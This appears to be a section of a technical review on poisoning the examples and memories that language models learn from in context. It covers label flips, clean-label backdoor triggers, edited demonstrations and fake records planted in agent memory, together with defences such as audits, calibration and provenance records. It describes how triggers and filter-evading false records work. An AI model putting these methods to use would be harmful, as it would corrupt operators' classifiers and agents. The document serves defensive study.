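An attacker who controls the full prompt has little reason to tamper with labels, because editing the instructions is simpler and works better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, planted a hidden trigger in the demonstrations of a film-review prompt. In the least effective arrangement, GPT-4 gave the attacker's label to 11% of the queries that contained the trigger. When they also described the trigger in the instructions, the figure rose to 100%, and GPT-4 still classified 95% of ordinary reviews correctly.

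The objection is much weaker for a shared pool of examples, where an annotator may be able to choose a label from a fixed list but not change the text or the system's instructions. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses such an attacker, who sets the preference labels on pairs of model outputs but cannot alter the outputs. The paper concerns training, but annotators of an example pool could have the same powers. Similarly, a user who reports a correct decision as a mistake may change its label in a feedback log without ever seeing the prompt.

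Documents and agent memories fall in between. An attacker can usually write free text in them, including instructions, but security filters look for instructions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested four filters on attempts to poison an agent's memory. The best filter caught 84% of attempts that contained commands or other telltale patterns, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. A false example can therefore be useful to an attacker even when a command would have more effect on the model.

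### Three different aims

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on training data into three kinds: untargeted attacks lower accuracy in general, targeted attacks cause particular errors, and backdoors take effect only when an input contains a hidden trigger. Attackers can pursue the same aims by changing the examples in a prompt, but these aims require very different amounts of tampering.

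Bodner's tests suggest that an attacker would have to mislabel a large part of the example pool to lower overall accuracy a lot. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal a drop that large.

An attacker may need to alter only a few examples to force one label onto one kind of text. Suppose an attacker controls three examples in a pool of 10,000. A system that picks five examples at random will include at least one of them in about 0.15% of its prompts. A system that retrieves similar examples may include all three whenever a query resembles them. The attacker can also give all three the same wrong label, which does more harm than three different wrong labels.

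A trigger need not change the answer to any ordinary query. Researchers therefore report two numbers, the model's accuracy on clean queries and

attack success rate = triggered queries that get the attacker's label / triggered queries that should get another label

If one query in a thousand contains the trigger, even an attack that always succeeds lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for any practical accuracy test to detect.

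### Misleading demonstrations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues' *DecodingTrust* tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results describe older models. It used three kinds of misleading demonstration, two of which had only correct labels.

The first was a near-copy of the query with a small change that gave it a different correct label. A model that copied labels from similar texts, as GPT-J had tended to do, would get the query wrong. Neither model did this, and on several grammar tasks the near-copy greatly improved accuracy. On one of them, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 54% with 16 random demonstrations to 87% when the researchers added the near-copy at the end. They conclude that the models understood the difference between the two texts. They may be right, but these were yes-or-no tasks in which the near-copy and the query always had opposite labels, so a model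 that simply gave the opposite of the near-copy's label would also have scored well.

In the second test, each prompt combined eight ordinary demonstrations with eight that shared an irrelevant grammatical feature and had the same correct label. The effect depended on the feature, and some of these prompts improved GPT-4's accuracy. With one feature, involving verbs, its accuracy fell to 51%, from 58% without demonstrations, and it gave nearly every query the same label. But it already leaned heavily towards one label without demonstrations, so the prompt made an existing bias worse.

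In the third test, the researchers added a trigger to eight of 16 negative film reviews and relabelled those eight as positive. GPT-4 gave the attacker's label to up to 97% of triggered queries, compared with at most 30% for GPT-3.5. Subtler triggers succeeded about a third of the time on GPT-4. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 95%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4 being better at following patterns and instructions, which fits the evidence that larger models follow flipped labels more closely.

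### Small edits to a pool of examples

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can edit part of an example pool and wants to lower accuracy in general. The attacker does not know which model will process the examples, what the queries will be, or how many examples each prompt will contain.

The attack makes small edits to the example texts and leaves every label unchanged. The researchers chose edits that would disturb a model's internal activations as much as possible. For open models, they prepared the edits on the model under attack. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals they could not see, they used Llama-2-7B instead. The table gives accuracy averaged over five classification datasets, with five examples per prompt. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers replaced up to five words in every example in the pool with near-synonyms.

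| Model | Original examples | Random labels | Edited texts, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.3 | 57.9 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 75.1 |

The edits did more harm than random labels in all three models. He and colleagues write that random labels lowered scores by less than seven points, in line with Min and colleagues, but this is true of only some of their own results. With random labels, Llama-2-7B lost 6.5 points on film reviews and almost 30 on a dataset of emotions.

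Llama-2-7B did surprisingly poorly with edited texts, scoring 18.5% on film reviews when guessing between two labels would give about 50%. The examples didn't teach a reversed rule, because their labels were still correct. The model may often have stopped answering with either label. If so, part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, which an operator would notice quickly.

The tests with partial access are more realistic. Editing 10% of the pool lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on film reviews by just over seven points, and editing 20% lowered it by 15. If 10% of the pool is edited and each prompt uses five examples drawn at random, 41% of prompts would contain at least one edited example (1 − 0.9⁵). If accuracy fell only on those prompts, it would have fallen by about 17 points on average. Editing 10% of the texts lowered accuracy at least as much as randomising every label in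 the pool.

The earlier paper *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) also found that tampered demonstrations can cause errors on inputs the attacker has never seen. It reported that adding more demonstrations can make the problem worse.

### A trigger that passes a label check

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, planted triggers without mislabeling any examples. They added a trigger to some examples of the target class, such as negative reviews, and kept their correct labels. The model then tended to answer "negative" to any query that contained the trigger. In a second version, the trigger was a change to the template around the examples, and the attacker did not have to alter the user's text.

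They tested models with between 1.3 and 180 billion parameters. The table shows the first version of the attack on film reviews.

| Model | Clean accuracy, normal prompt | Clean accuracy, poisoned prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.9 | 88.0 | 98.7 |
| OPT-13B | 92.0 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| OPT-66B | 92.9 | 93.4 | 98.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 82.9 | 84.6 | 96.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 93.5 |
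| Falcon-180B | 93.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and in four of the six models it rose slightly. Larger models were not reliably safer. The success rate grew with the number of demonstrations that contained the trigger, which is good evidence that the demonstrations caused the effect. The success rate also depended heavily on details of the attack. In OPT-6.7B, moving the trigger within the text cut it from nearly 100% to about 20%.

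The attack also succeeded every time against five OPT models on OLID, a dataset of offensive posts, but this result is harder to interpret because clean accuracy was only about 72% to 77%. A model that gave nearly every post the more common label might reach that accuracy. If that label was also the attacker's target, the measured success rate would be near 100% even if the model had learned nothing about the trigger.

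Someone who compares each text with its label will find nothing wrong, because each example is correct. The false information is in the pattern across examples. Write t for the presence of the trigger. Then

in the poisoned prompt: p(negative | t) = 1

in ordinary reviews: p(negative | t) ≈ p(negative)

Even if experts relabelled the whole prompt, the trigger would remain, because they would assign the same labels again. Researchers call this kind of attack a clean-label attack, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines as one whose labels must pass a human check. The edits in the study by He and colleagues would pass too, but performance tests could reveal them because they lower accuracy on ordinary queries. Such tests are less likely to reveal a trigger, which leaves ordinary performance almost intact.

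The main weakness of this evidence is that Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker controls the whole deployment, including how the prompt is built, while users can only submit queries. Such an attacker could also add an instruction, which worked better in the GPT-4 test. The study does not show that someone who adds examples to a large pool, but has no say in which ones the system picks, could produce the same effect. Harmful demonstrations can also weaken a model's refusals, according to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite.

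### Models that read tables instead of text

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared label flips, triggers and the selection of genuine examples in one setting, using tabular foundation models instead of language models. These models read rows of numbers with their labels and then classify new rows, without any change to their weights. The researchers tested two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on detecting malicious network traffic. Each model read 2,000 labelled rows and classified 1,000 others, and the researchers repeated every test five times. The results below are for one of the experiment's two datasets.

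| Attack | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious rows relabelled as benign, at the 10% setting | 99.6% accuracy | 99.2% accuracy |
| The same, at the 20% setting | 98.9% accuracy | 88.2% accuracy |
| Trigger and wrong label in 10 of the 2,000 rows | 95.9% attack success | 99.7% attack success |
| 20% of rows chosen for closeness to the other class, all genuine and correct | 99.6% accuracy | 99.7% accuracy |

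Ten rows with a trigger gave the attacker almost complete control over predictions for inputs containing that trigger, while hundreds of label flips without a trigger had little effect on TabPFN-2.5. Wrong labels are evidently a poor way to lower accuracy when there are also thousands of correct examples. Correct examples don't counteract a trigger in the same way because none of them contain it.

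The trigger effect was probably strong partly because of the experiment's design. The main trigger set some features to values far outside the normal range, which made it easy for the model to detect and would make it easy to filter out. All the models scored above 99% on clean data, so harder tasks might give different results. Choosing genuine rows did no measurable harm, but Nassiri and colleagues tested only one way of choosing them and warn against generalising from it.

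### Poisoned memories in current agents

The closest tests of deliberate tampering on current language models involve the memories of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent's memory may contain records of earlier tasks and how they turned out. Such a record resembles a demonstration, with the task as input and the outcome as label. None of the three studies below planted wrong class labels in a shared pool, so Bodner's tests, which had no attacker, remain the closest measurement of the effect of such labels.

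Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could only place text in material that the agent would read, such as a web page or a file, and had no direct access to the agent's memory. In one attack, the text was a fake record of a past success, written to look like the agent's own. The table compares this attack with a direct command to remember something. The last column is the product of the two before it.

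| Agent | Attack | Entered memory | If stored, affected a later session | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Direct command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| OpenClaw | False record | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| HERMES | Direct command | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| HERMES | False record | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |

False records got into memory more often than direct commands but had less influence once there, so direct commands succeeded more often overall. A filter could reverse this. The best filter in the study missed, on average, about 16% of attempts with telltale patterns and 57.5% of those without. If it missed direct commands at the first rate and false records at the second, direct commands would succeed 5.7% of the time on HERMES and false records 14.9%. On OpenClaw, the figures would be 1.3% and 2.1%.

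The difference between the agents comes largely from their design. HERMES stores information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model asks for it. Dash and colleagues did not study memory shared by several users, where one user could poison the examples that another user's agent reads.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna. They planted an instruction, so the study covers how bad entries survive in a memory but not how labels affect predictions. Before they optimised the attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. In four of the five systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only about a quarter of the sessions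 that retrieved the planted text.

The attack weakened when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then followed the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never in one memory system, mainly because the text was retrieved less often when it had to compete with harmless entries for a place in the prompt. But in the most affected system, 45% of runs still went wrong at least once, because a bad entry has many chances to affect a long-running agent.

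An attacker may not need false records. For the MemForm benchmark, Pan and colleagues had six current models form a memory from a set of past experiences and then use it to make decisions. They tampered with the set in several ways. The table shows how often the tampering changed a correct decision to the one the attacker wanted in multiple-choice tests. It covers the least affected model, the most affected model and GPT-5.6-Luna.

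| Tampering | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented records replace some genuine ones | 19.1% | 48.7% | 78.5% |
| Memory keeps only a chosen subset of genuine records | 52.4% | 68.3% | 84.3% |
| Memory takes in the same genuine records in a chosen order | 37.1% | 74.5% | 95.1% |

Choosing among genuine records misled all three models more often than inventing new ones. Claude Sonnet 5 made the right decision in 93.7% of the affected test cases when it had all the genuine records, but in only 47.6% when it had the chosen subset. For the tabular models, inventing records was more effective. This is probably because those models still had 1,600 randomly chosen rows to rely on, whereas the MemForm researchers built each scenario so that the chosen records would favour the wrong decision.

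These percentages overstate the risk to a typical deployed agent. Pan and colleagues assume the attacker can already influence which records the memory keeps or the order in which it receives them, and they don't estimate how hard that would be. They also count only queries that a model handled correctly both without a memory and with a clean one, so the set of queries differs somewhat between models.

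Some newer models respond to tampering by declining to answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested question answering with poisoned documents and found that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained and seldom repeated the planted claim, while GPT-4o-mini was more easily misled. A classifier restricted to a fixed list of labels can abstain only if the list includes that option. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from giving useful answers also succeeds when the model abstains.

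## Ways to limit the harm from wrong labels

Some unusual labels are deliberate, so a defence that makes a model ignore them all will also make it ignore legitimate rules. Here is a prompt from a moderation system:

```
Comment: You look lovely in that photo.   Label: violation
Comment: The meeting moved to noon.       Label: allowed
Comment: Great haircut, by the way!       Label: violation
Comment: Who has the projector?           Label: allowed
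Comment: That jacket suits you.           Label:
```

Suppose the examples in a moderation prompt label compliments about appearance as "violation". If the prompt belongs to a workplace forum that bans all remarks about colleagues' appearance, those labels are right, and a model that relied on the usual meaning of "violation" would fail to enforce the policy. If it belongs to a photo-sharing site with no such rule, where a contractor misread the guidelines, the right answer is "allowed", and a model that follows the examples will delete compliments. Because the model reads the same text in both cases, it can't be right in both, however capable it is, unless it also has something that distinguishes them, such as a written policy or a record of who set the labels.

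Whether to follow the examples is then partly a matter of odds and costs. Let q be the probability that the labels are deliberate, F the cost of following a mistake and I the cost of ignoring a real rule. Following is the better bet when

q > F / (F + I)

If deleting a compliment by mistake is half as bad as missing a violation, the threshold is one third. A pool that only the policy team can edit should be well above that threshold, but a log that any user can influence may not be.

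Examples can also correct a wrong prior. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 demonstrations substantially raised the probability that models gave to the correct colour or count, even though training had strongly favoured a different answer.

The trade-off is mildest for scattered errors. In principle, a model could discount one odd label among eight and still adopt a rule when all eight labels support it. Labels that are wrong in a consistent way look exactly like labels that follow an intended rule, and most of the defences below fail on them.

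### Auditing the pool

Correcting labels before they reach a prompt avoids the trade-off, because a person who knows the policy makes the decision. But checking labels at random is slow, so it is better to know which ones to check first. In Bodner's tests, when 30% of the pool had wrong labels, auditing a random tenth of it recovered only about one of the seven points that Jev had lost.

*DemoShapley* (2024) ranks examples by their Shapley value, which is the average change in performance when an example joins random sets of the others. The researchers changed 10 labels in pools of 100 examples and counted how many of the 10 came near the bottom of the ranking. Even a rival method based on influence scores put five or six of them in the bottom 20 each time, compared with the two expected from a random order. A reviewer who read those 20 examples would find about half the errors. *DETAIL*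 (2024) also ranks examples to find mislabelled ones, and its researchers tested it on film reviews, news topics and subjective sentences. A ranking based on accuracy needs test labels from a different source than the pool's labels, because if the same annotator labelled both, the faulty examples will appear to help.

A second approach uses the model's probabilities. An example with a wrong label tends to have high perplexity, meaning that the model gives it a low probability, but so does an unusual text with a correct label. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) therefore compares each retrieved example with similar ones and replaces it if its perplexity is high relative to theirs. This local ranking took a fifth as long as ranking the whole pool and did better in most cases. It also improved two standard retrieval methods on text classification. According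 to the paper, the method may fail when 60% or more of the labels are wrong, because most of the similar examples then have wrong labels too.

That limit applies to each neighbourhood separately, so it can matter even when few labels in the whole pool are wrong. In the moderation pool where one annotator labelled every veiled threat as harassment, only 1% of the labels were wrong, but nearly all the neighbours of a veiled threat had the same wrong label. Local ranking would not flag these errors. For the same reason, it would not flag examples that follow a consistent house rule, whereas a global ranking might flag all of them.

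A reviewer who can't settle a doubtful label can drop the example. Bodner's results suggest that this helps if the label has more than a 43% chance of being wrong (1.8/4.2). With three correct examples of the query's class in the prompt, deleting one lowered Jev's score by 1.8 points, while mislabeling it lowered the score by 4.2. If all three came from the same source and are either all right or all wrong, with the same wrong label, the threshold for dropping them all falls to 29% (19.4/67.2). These thresholds come from one model and would differ for others.

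*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang and Song, 2024) borrows methods from supervised training on noisy data and reports that its method can protect against the loss of performance from wrong labels.

### Balancing and spreading the examples

Balancing the classes counters majority-label bias but doesn't correct wrong labels, because the balancing relies on those same labels. A prompt with four examples labeled "positive" and four labeled "negative" may still include two negative reviews labeled "positive".

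Drawing examples from different sources does more to limit the harm. Several errors that agree are much worse than a single one, so a retrieval system can limit how many examples it takes from one annotator, one batch of work or one group of near-identical texts. If such a limit had let in only one of three matching errors and correct examples had replaced the other two, Jev's loss in Bodner's test would have been 4.2 points instead of 67.2. However, the limit sometimes replaces a close match with a more distant one, which lowers accuracy when the labels are right.

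*Learn to Select* (2025) chooses few-shot examples by label distribution as well as similarity. Its method scored 3.2 to 4.4 points higher than two other reranking methods when the pool of examples came from a different domain than the queries. The paper describes the method as robust to reversed labels, but choosing different examples can't help much if the whole pool is mislabeled in the same way.

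Putting the most trusted examples last may also help. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that a wrong demonstration did more harm late in the prompt, and that the disturbance inside the model faded as correct demonstrations followed it. But the effect of position varied between models in Qiu and colleagues' tests, so an operator would have to test the order on the model in use.

### Comparing answers with and without demonstrations

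A system can also request each answer twice, with and without demonstrations, and send disagreements to a person. This requires a second call for each answer, and it produces many false alarms because useful demonstrations change answers too. Correct demonstrations raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points, so they must have changed at least 7.7% of its answers.

The check also misses wrong labels that match the model's answers without examples. If the model already calls veiled threats harassment, and an annotator mistakenly labels them the same way, there is no disagreement to flag. The check can also flag correct labels that follow an organization's own definition, since that definition is supposed to change the model's answers.

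The comparison is probably more useful across many queries than for a single one. If disagreements over one label jump from 8% of queries to 20% within a week, someone should read the examples behind them. It is unclear how much harm this would prevent in practice.

### Calibration

With two classes, calibration works on m, the margin of "positive" over "negative":

m = log p(positive) − log p(negative)

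The model answers "positive" when m is above zero. Contextual calibration subtracts the margin for an empty query such as "N/A":

calibrated m = m − m("N/A")

This is equivalent to dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". Domain-context calibration uses random words from the task's own texts instead and averages over several such strings. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, use the real queries:

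calibrated m = m − average m over a batch of queries

The table shows batch calibration applied to four invented reviews. The first prompt has six "positive" labels and two "negative" ones, and the second has flipped labels. The figures are probabilities of "positive".

| Review | Unbalanced prompt | Calibrated | Flipped prompt | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
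| Good | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Bad | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Bad | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With the unbalanced prompt, the model answers "positive" every time. The average margin is 1.60 nats, and subtracting it makes all four answers right. With the flipped prompt, all four answers are wrong, and subtracting the average margin of 0.15 nats changes none of them. Subtracting a constant keeps the reviews in the same order, and both bad reviews rank above both good ones, so the best any constant can do is get two of the four answers right by giving every review the same label.

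For a similar reason, adding a constant cannot correct errors confined to one kind of text. A constant large enough to correct the predictions for the veiled threats would also move every other comment towards "threat".

Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on Google's PaLM 2 models with one demonstration per class. Averaged over 13 tasks, batch calibration raised the small model's accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% and the large one's from 75.2% to 81.1%. Contextual calibration raised the large model's accuracy to 77.8% but lowered the small one's to 62.4%, probably because it estimates bias from an "N/A" query. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the query puts "N/A" in place of both. The two texts then match, which biases the model towards saying that the sentence answers the question. Correcting for this false bias cut the small model's accuracy from 81.2%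 to 56.9%. The researchers didn't add wrong labels, so the gains show how well calibration removes bias in general, whatever its cause.

Batch calibration needs only about ten unlabelled queries, but it can wrongly correct for a class's rarity as if it were bias. If few comments are threats, the average margin of "threat" over "allowed" might be −2.4 nats. A comment with only a 10% probability of being a threat has a margin of −2.2, so the system would flag it after calibration. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that scales the correction by a factor chosen using labelled data, which would limit this problem. In their tests, this version raised average accuracy by another point.

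#### Calibration that can reverse an answer

Reversing a flipped mapping requires a multiplier as well as a constant:

calibrated m = w × m + b

Setting w to −1 and b to 0 would correct every answer in the flipped column above. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, fit both numbers for each class. They hide some of the demonstrations, have the model predict their labels from the rest, and choose the w and b that make those predictions most accurate. (*Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (2024) also learns a correction with a multiplier and a constant, but applies it to the probabilities.)

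Across nine datasets and three models with about 7 billion parameters, macro-F1 was on average 11.1 points higher with the method of Gundem and colleagues than with no calibration, and 7.1 points higher than with batch calibration. On film reviews with five grades, one model's accuracy rose from 24% to 44%, and w was negative for one of the grades. The method can be slow. With eight demonstrations and predictions averaged over six smaller prompts, it took 260 seconds to process 256 queries, while simpler calibration took 11 seconds.

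Even so, it would not repair a mislabelled prompt, because it is fitted to the prompt's own labels. If every demonstration has a flipped label and the model only partly follows the flip, the fitted correction will make it follow the flip more closely. The workplace forum wants this, but the photo-sharing site needs the opposite. Gundem and colleagues warn that their method may reinforce biased labels in the prompt. Undoing a flip takes a separate set of examples with trusted labels, and an operator who has one could use it as the demonstrations instead.

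### Written label definitions

A written definition can convey a house rule without relying on unusual examples. Definitions help most when the label alone doesn't make its meaning clear. In a catalogue of software tools with invented brand names, Jev chose the right tool 5.8% of the time, and adding a one-line description of each tool raised this by 25 points. Six other models gained 17 to 40 points. Descriptions made almost no difference when the names were already clear.

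These tests show that models use definitions when they have no better clue, but wrong examples are a strong competing one. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, correct definitions did little to offset swapped labels. A definition won't override three bad examples, but it is still worth writing because it gives reviewers a standard for auditing the pool.

### Training and tuning for noise

Context Tuning keeps a model's weights fixed and adjusts what the model has stored about the demonstrations. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, start from the keys and values that the demonstrations produce at each layer. They then change these numbers step by step to minimise

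−Σ log p(label i | input i, keys and values of the other demonstrations)

Leaving out example i stops the model from looking up the answer. The researchers also drop random tokens during tuning to reduce overfitting. The table compares the method with ordinary prompting when the labels are correct.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary prompting | Context Tuning | Tuning time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
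| 26 language tasks | GPT-2 | 35.6% | 44.2% | 145 s |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Llama 3.2, 3B | 41.2% | 43.7% | 9 s |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | Llama 3, 8B | 50.4% | 57.9% | 7 s |

On the first two benchmarks, the researchers also replaced up to 75% of the demonstrations' answers with wrong options. Context Tuning outperformed ordinary prompting at every level. But when questions have four options and 75% of the answers are replaced with randomly chosen wrong ones, the answers carry no information about which option is right. The advantage at 75% must therefore come from something else, probably the format and the kind of question, much as Min and colleagues found for random labels.

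The errors in this test were also unrelated to one another. If the labels were flipped consistently, the same procedure would fit the flip, since it too treats the prompt's labels as correct. Tuning takes seconds or minutes per set of examples, which suits a fixed prompt but not a system that retrieves new examples for every query. It also requires access to the model's internals. Without the two safeguards against overfitting, tuning did slightly worse than ordinary prompting on MMLU.

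Training can also change how the model treats its whole context. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) introduces training data that pairs questions with random documents, old chat messages or misleading passages, so that a model learns to find the answer despite them. This should help with irrelevant material in a prompt, but wrong labels are harder to handle because they look relevant and have the same form as right ones. Symbol tuning, by contrast, makes models follow arbitrary labels more readily.

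### Changing attention

A milder intervention is to spread the model's attention over more examples. Attention weights depend on a temperature τ:

weight of a token = e^(score/τ) / Σ e^(score/τ)

Suppose that a near-copy of the query has a score of 3 and seven other examples each have a score of 1. Raising τ from 1 to 2 reduces the near-copy's share of the attention from 51% to 28%, whether its label is right or wrong.

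Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derive the best temperature for a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from its prompt. In the simplest case, noise in the labels raises the best τ by roughly

σ² / (b × l)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, b is the variance of the true weights across tasks and l is the length of the prompt in examples. More noise calls for more averaging, but the adjustment matters less in a long prompt, which averages out more of the noise anyway. They then tested Llama-2-7B on science questions with wrong but plausible answers in the demonstrations. Choosing a suitable temperature improved its score, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, as the theory predicts. Averaging can cancel errors that point in different directions, but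 not errors that agree.

Removing individual attention heads is less predictable. In Jiao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B, removing five vulnerability heads had no effect, while removing eight raised accuracy by a relative 11%. Removing heads that copy labels would probably also make a model worse at following a house definition.

### Whether written reasoning helps

A model that reasons before it answers could notice that its examples look wrong, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a test with every label flipped in which noticing didn't stop the model from following them. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a large open model that writes out its reasoning, prompts with 32 film-review demonstrations and no instruction, then scored its answers to 100 queries against the gold labels.

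| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

A fall from 98% to 6% means that the model reversed between 92% and 96% of its answers. Yet it lost only four points when a quarter of the labels were wrong. On this easy task, the model resisted scattered errors but followed a consistent rule, which is close to what an operator would want if consistent rules were always deliberate. No instruction contradicted the labels, so following them was a reasonable reading of the prompt. The researchers did not run the test without reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning made the model follow the labels more or less.

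A monitor that flags unusually long reasoning might catch some prompts with wrong labels, though it would also flag difficult queries. The model's reasoning grew sixfold when most but not all of the labels were wrong, and was almost three times its normal length when all of them were flipped. In one case with 75% wrong labels, the model considered whether the labels were simply reversed, rejected that idea, and settled on a rule about how many times the letter "e" occurs.

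Other studies also give little evidence that step-by-step reasoning protects against wrong labels. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested worked examples with wrong answers or wrong explanations. The errors had minimal effect with four or five examples, but with 40, faulty explanations halved accuracy on date problems and school mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model also followed flipped labels on some tasks when it reasoned step by step.

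Reasoning models can misuse correct examples too. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), they often treat a demonstration that shares many words with the query as the same problem, and copy its steps or even its conclusion. In one case, the demonstration and the query both involved the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration showed how to make two four-digit numbers nearly equal, and the model used that method on a question about divisibility by 22. This resembles the copying that Lyu and colleagues found in GPT-J, except that the reasoning model also gives an argument for its answer.

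### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. Under an instruction hierarchy, the model follows a user's request only where it doesn't conflict with the developer's system message. Separating the two kinds of message is not enough to establish this priority. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models did not reliably put the system message first even in simple formatting conflicts, such as whether to answer in English or French.

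Training improves how well models follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by priority. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about which instruction ranks higher. Half the user messages in its training prompts conflict with the system message. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on conflicts between whole goals, a type missing from earlier training sets. Both models became significantly better at following the hierarchy on tasks not seen in training, and their average performance on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

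None of this work measures label following. The evaluations that *IH-Benchmark* (2026) reviews cover conflicts between system and user messages, levels of privilege and tool outputs, but not conflicts between a policy and the labels of examples. The training may not carry over to labels, because a label is evidence about the task rather than a command.

Ranking parts of the prompt by source could also make wrong labels more harmful. A retrieval system often inserts pool examples into the developer's message, so a careless annotator's label would be given the developer's authority. It would make more sense to put the policy in the system message and the examples in a lower-ranked part of the prompt, but then the policy has to state every in-house definition that the examples used to supply.

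### Defences against an adversary

Unlike accidental errors, an adversary can adapt to a defence. Prompt wording is an especially weak defence. In Bodner's tests, a sentence warning the model about manipulation failed against an automated search for ways round it. A label audit won't find a trigger attached to correctly labelled examples, and an attacker who knows the limit on examples per annotator can open more accounts. Controls on who may write to the example pool should come first, because they don't depend on how the model reads a prompt.

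The most important control is to keep suggestions separate from the live pool of examples. Users may report a decision as wrong and annotators may propose labels, but a proposal enters the pool only after a second person approves it. An attacker then needs the access of two people, or a careless reviewer. The control has to cover which examples are kept as well as what is written in them, since Pan and colleagues misled current models by choosing which genuine records a memory kept.

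Each example should also carry a record of where its text came from, who or what set its label, when, and under which version of the policy. With such records, an operator can:

- exclude labels that predate a change of policy
- limit the number of examples per contributor in one prompt
- keep the classifier's own past decisions out of its examples
- remove everything from an account that turns out to be malicious

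Records of origin also supply q in the formula for following unusual labels. Once someone finds a hidden trigger, the records show what else the same contributor added, though they won't reveal the trigger itself. A dishonest contributor could falsify these records, so the system should write them automatically and not let contributors edit them.

### Testing after each model update

A vendor's update can change label sensitivity, as the one from Jev 1.13 to Jev 1.14 did, and a test on clean prompts may not reveal it. A regression test, which repeats fixed checks after every change, can detect this if it covers both sides of the trade-off:

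| Prompt | What the operator wants |
|---|---|
| Correct examples | Accuracy no lower than before |
| One wrong label among several correct ones | Few changed answers |
| Several wrong labels that agree | A known loss, measured for each class |
| Examples of a house definition, with the written policy | Answers that follow the definition |
| No examples | A baseline that shows whether examples still help |

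An update may improve the results in the second row by making the model ignore examples in general, and the fourth row would show that.

The test needs enough queries to detect a real change in accuracy. If an update changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of queries, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.1/n), which is 2.2 points for 200 queries and 1 point for 1,000. With 200 queries, a shift of 3.7 points, the difference between the two versions of Jev, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Bodner estimates that a test with 100 to 200 items would rank two nearly equal designs correctly only 56% to 64% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives because queries from the same class tend to change together. Rare classes, such as threats, also need their own sets of queries.
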